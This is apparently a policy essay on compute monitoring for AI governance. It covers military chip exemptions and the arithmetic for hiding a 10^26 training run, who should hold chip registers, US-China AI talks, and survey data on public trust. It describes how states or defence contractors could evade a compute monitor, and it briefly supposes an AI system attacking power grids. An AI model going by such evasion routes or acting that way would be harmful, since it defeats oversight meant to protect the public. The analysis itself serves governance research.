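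Suppose a country has a million chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and exempts 50,000 of them for its armed forces. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order in:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

5% of the country's chips could complete a very large training run in two months without the monitor seeing it. The monitor could conclude only that no run at a civilian site had passed the limit.

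If the country declared the number of exempt chips, the monitor could say a little more. It could calculate the most they could have done by running flat out for a year, about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, though not what they did do. To rule out a secret run above 10^26 in a year from the chip count alone, the exemption could be no larger than:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 3,200 chips

That is probably far fewer than a major military power would accept. The declaration would also have to be true. In Koopmanschap and Barten's count, 4.5 million frontier AI chips have no known owner, enough to hide many exemptions of this size.

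Armed forces also rent computing power from commercial clouds, so an exemption limited to military buildings would not cover some of their work. An exemption for military customers would cover it, but a developer with a defence contract could claim that its biggest training run was military. The monitor might need to see the contract to reject the claim, and the contract might be secret.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reverses the usual arrangement by suggesting a monitoring system limited to military AI. The system would track how much compute each participating country used for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This would address the most dangerous uses directly. But the article acknowledges that civilian and military models can look alike, so a country could train a military model in an ordinary data centre. Monitoring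 only military or only civilian AI would let countries hide training runs in the unmonitored sector.

### Where the authority could sit

The United States could act most quickly by expanding BIS, which already has the legal powers and many of the records. But BIS's mission includes national security, and in November the Treasury and the National Security Council showed how easily the White House can take over its decisions. A new commission whose members served fixed terms would be harder to redirect. Creating one would require a law, and the commissioners would be secure only if courts stopped a president from firing them without cause. The dismissed members of the privacy board are now litigating that issue.

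The EU's AI Office is better placed in one respect, because the EU has no equivalent of the NSA that could work alongside the office or use its findings. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers over models sold in Europe, but they do not include a register of chips, and most of the largest training runs happen outside Europe. Member states' intelligence services can also use national laws to approach cloud companies directly.

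The Chinese state is both a major supplier and the regulator of computing. Under a project that began in 2022, state-owned telecoms companies and local governments have built much of a national network of computing hubs, so officials may already be able to see much about who uses it. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian resources, and official policy encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology.

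Other governments would therefore put little trust in a Chinese civilian ministry's promise to keep compute records from the military. Little public evidence shows how often Chinese security agencies use such records. American law also gives the government ways to compel companies to cooperate, but companies can challenge an order in independent courts, and journalists can report on it. Court challenges and press reports have exposed or restrained surveillance in the United States, though often only after years.

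An international body would have no army to serve. It could keep the detailed records to itself and tell its members only whether each country had complied. This would suit compute better than the test-ban treaty's practice of sharing all the data. But the body would be slow, and it would depend on governments for staff, money and access. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force after three decades, though its monitoring system works. Members would also suspect the body of leaking information, as Iran suspected the IAEA, and it could never fully prove them wrong.

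### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An international body would need the United States and China, whose governments discussed AI several times in 2026. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

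The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The second question matters for civilian control because whichever body answers will tend to end up keeping the records. A line between trade ministries would suit a dispute about missing chips, while a line between military commands would be better for a cyberattack in progress.

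According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

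Compute monitoring could not check this promise, because a count of chips, or even a complete record of a training run, does not show whether an officer approved a strike. Monitoring could check a limit on the size of training runs, but the two governments have announced no such limit. Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The NSA now does much of the American testing for hacking ability, so a Chinese official who took part in the exchange might be sharing test methods with an intelligence agency.

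A treaty with inspectors seems remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump said at the November summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The talks could still help in smaller ways, such as by settling which agency in each country handles AI incidents.

### The case for military or intelligence control

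The case for having a security agency run compute monitoring is stronger than critics usually admit. Foreign spies would want a register of the world's AI chips and their users, and civilian agencies have a poor record of protecting such data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, including background checks for security clearances. An agency like the NSA has secure buildings, staff with clearances and long experience of foreign hackers' methods. But Edward Snowden took a large number of the NSA's documents, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools. Since both kinds of agency have lost secrets, the register would be safer if it held less data, whoever ran it.

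Detection is a stronger argument for involving security agencies, because finding undeclared chips takes the skills of intelligence services. The US Air Force detected the first Soviet nuclear test before any international monitoring system existed. This is a good reason for security agencies to look for hidden sites and tell the monitor what they find, but they do not need every lawful customer's records to do it.

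Some supporters would go further and question the aim of civilian control. They might argue that if compute decides which country has the strongest military, a government that keeps the data from its own generals puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals will not do the same. This is hard to dispute for records of foreign military programmes. But much of the register would come from companies and other governments, which had supplied the information for a limited purpose. If they expected it to reach targeting officers, they would supply less or falsify it, and the generals would end up knowing less than before. The size of this effect is uncertain. Cloud companies kept most of their customers after Snowden's disclosures, whereas Iraq and Iran both shut inspectors out after accusing them of spying.

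If a monitoring system were openly military, host countries could not complain of deception, as they could about the American seismograph network, and legislators would know which committee was responsible for it. That openness has some value when the system monitors only a country's own companies. But it would make an international system unworkable, because no government would knowingly let a rival's armed forces install sensors in its data centres.

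The need for speed is another argument for military control. If an AI system were attacking power grids, a civilian monitor that needed a judge's approval to identify the data centre running it would be too slow. A narrow emergency rule could let the monitor disclose a single site immediately and justify the disclosure to a court within days. The rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data already include an exception for threats to life.

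### Whom the public trusts with AI

Opinion surveys give advocates of civilian control only limited support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, just over half trusted the EU, a little over a third trusted the United States and about a quarter trusted China. These results favour monitoring by a European or international body over monitoring by an American or Chinese one, although Pew asked about AI regulation in general.

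Surveys that ask about armed forces find relatively high public confidence in them to handle AI. A study by the University of Queensland and KPMG (2023) covered 17 countries and found that people had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI, and less in governments and companies. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found a similar pattern in a 2018 survey of Americans. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, and roughly the same share had that much confidence in university researchers.

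Much of this probably reflects general respect for soldiers and scientists rather than a considered view about AI. None of the three surveys asked who should hold records of chips and customers. Someone who trusts the army to build AI may still not want it to read a cloud company's customer list.
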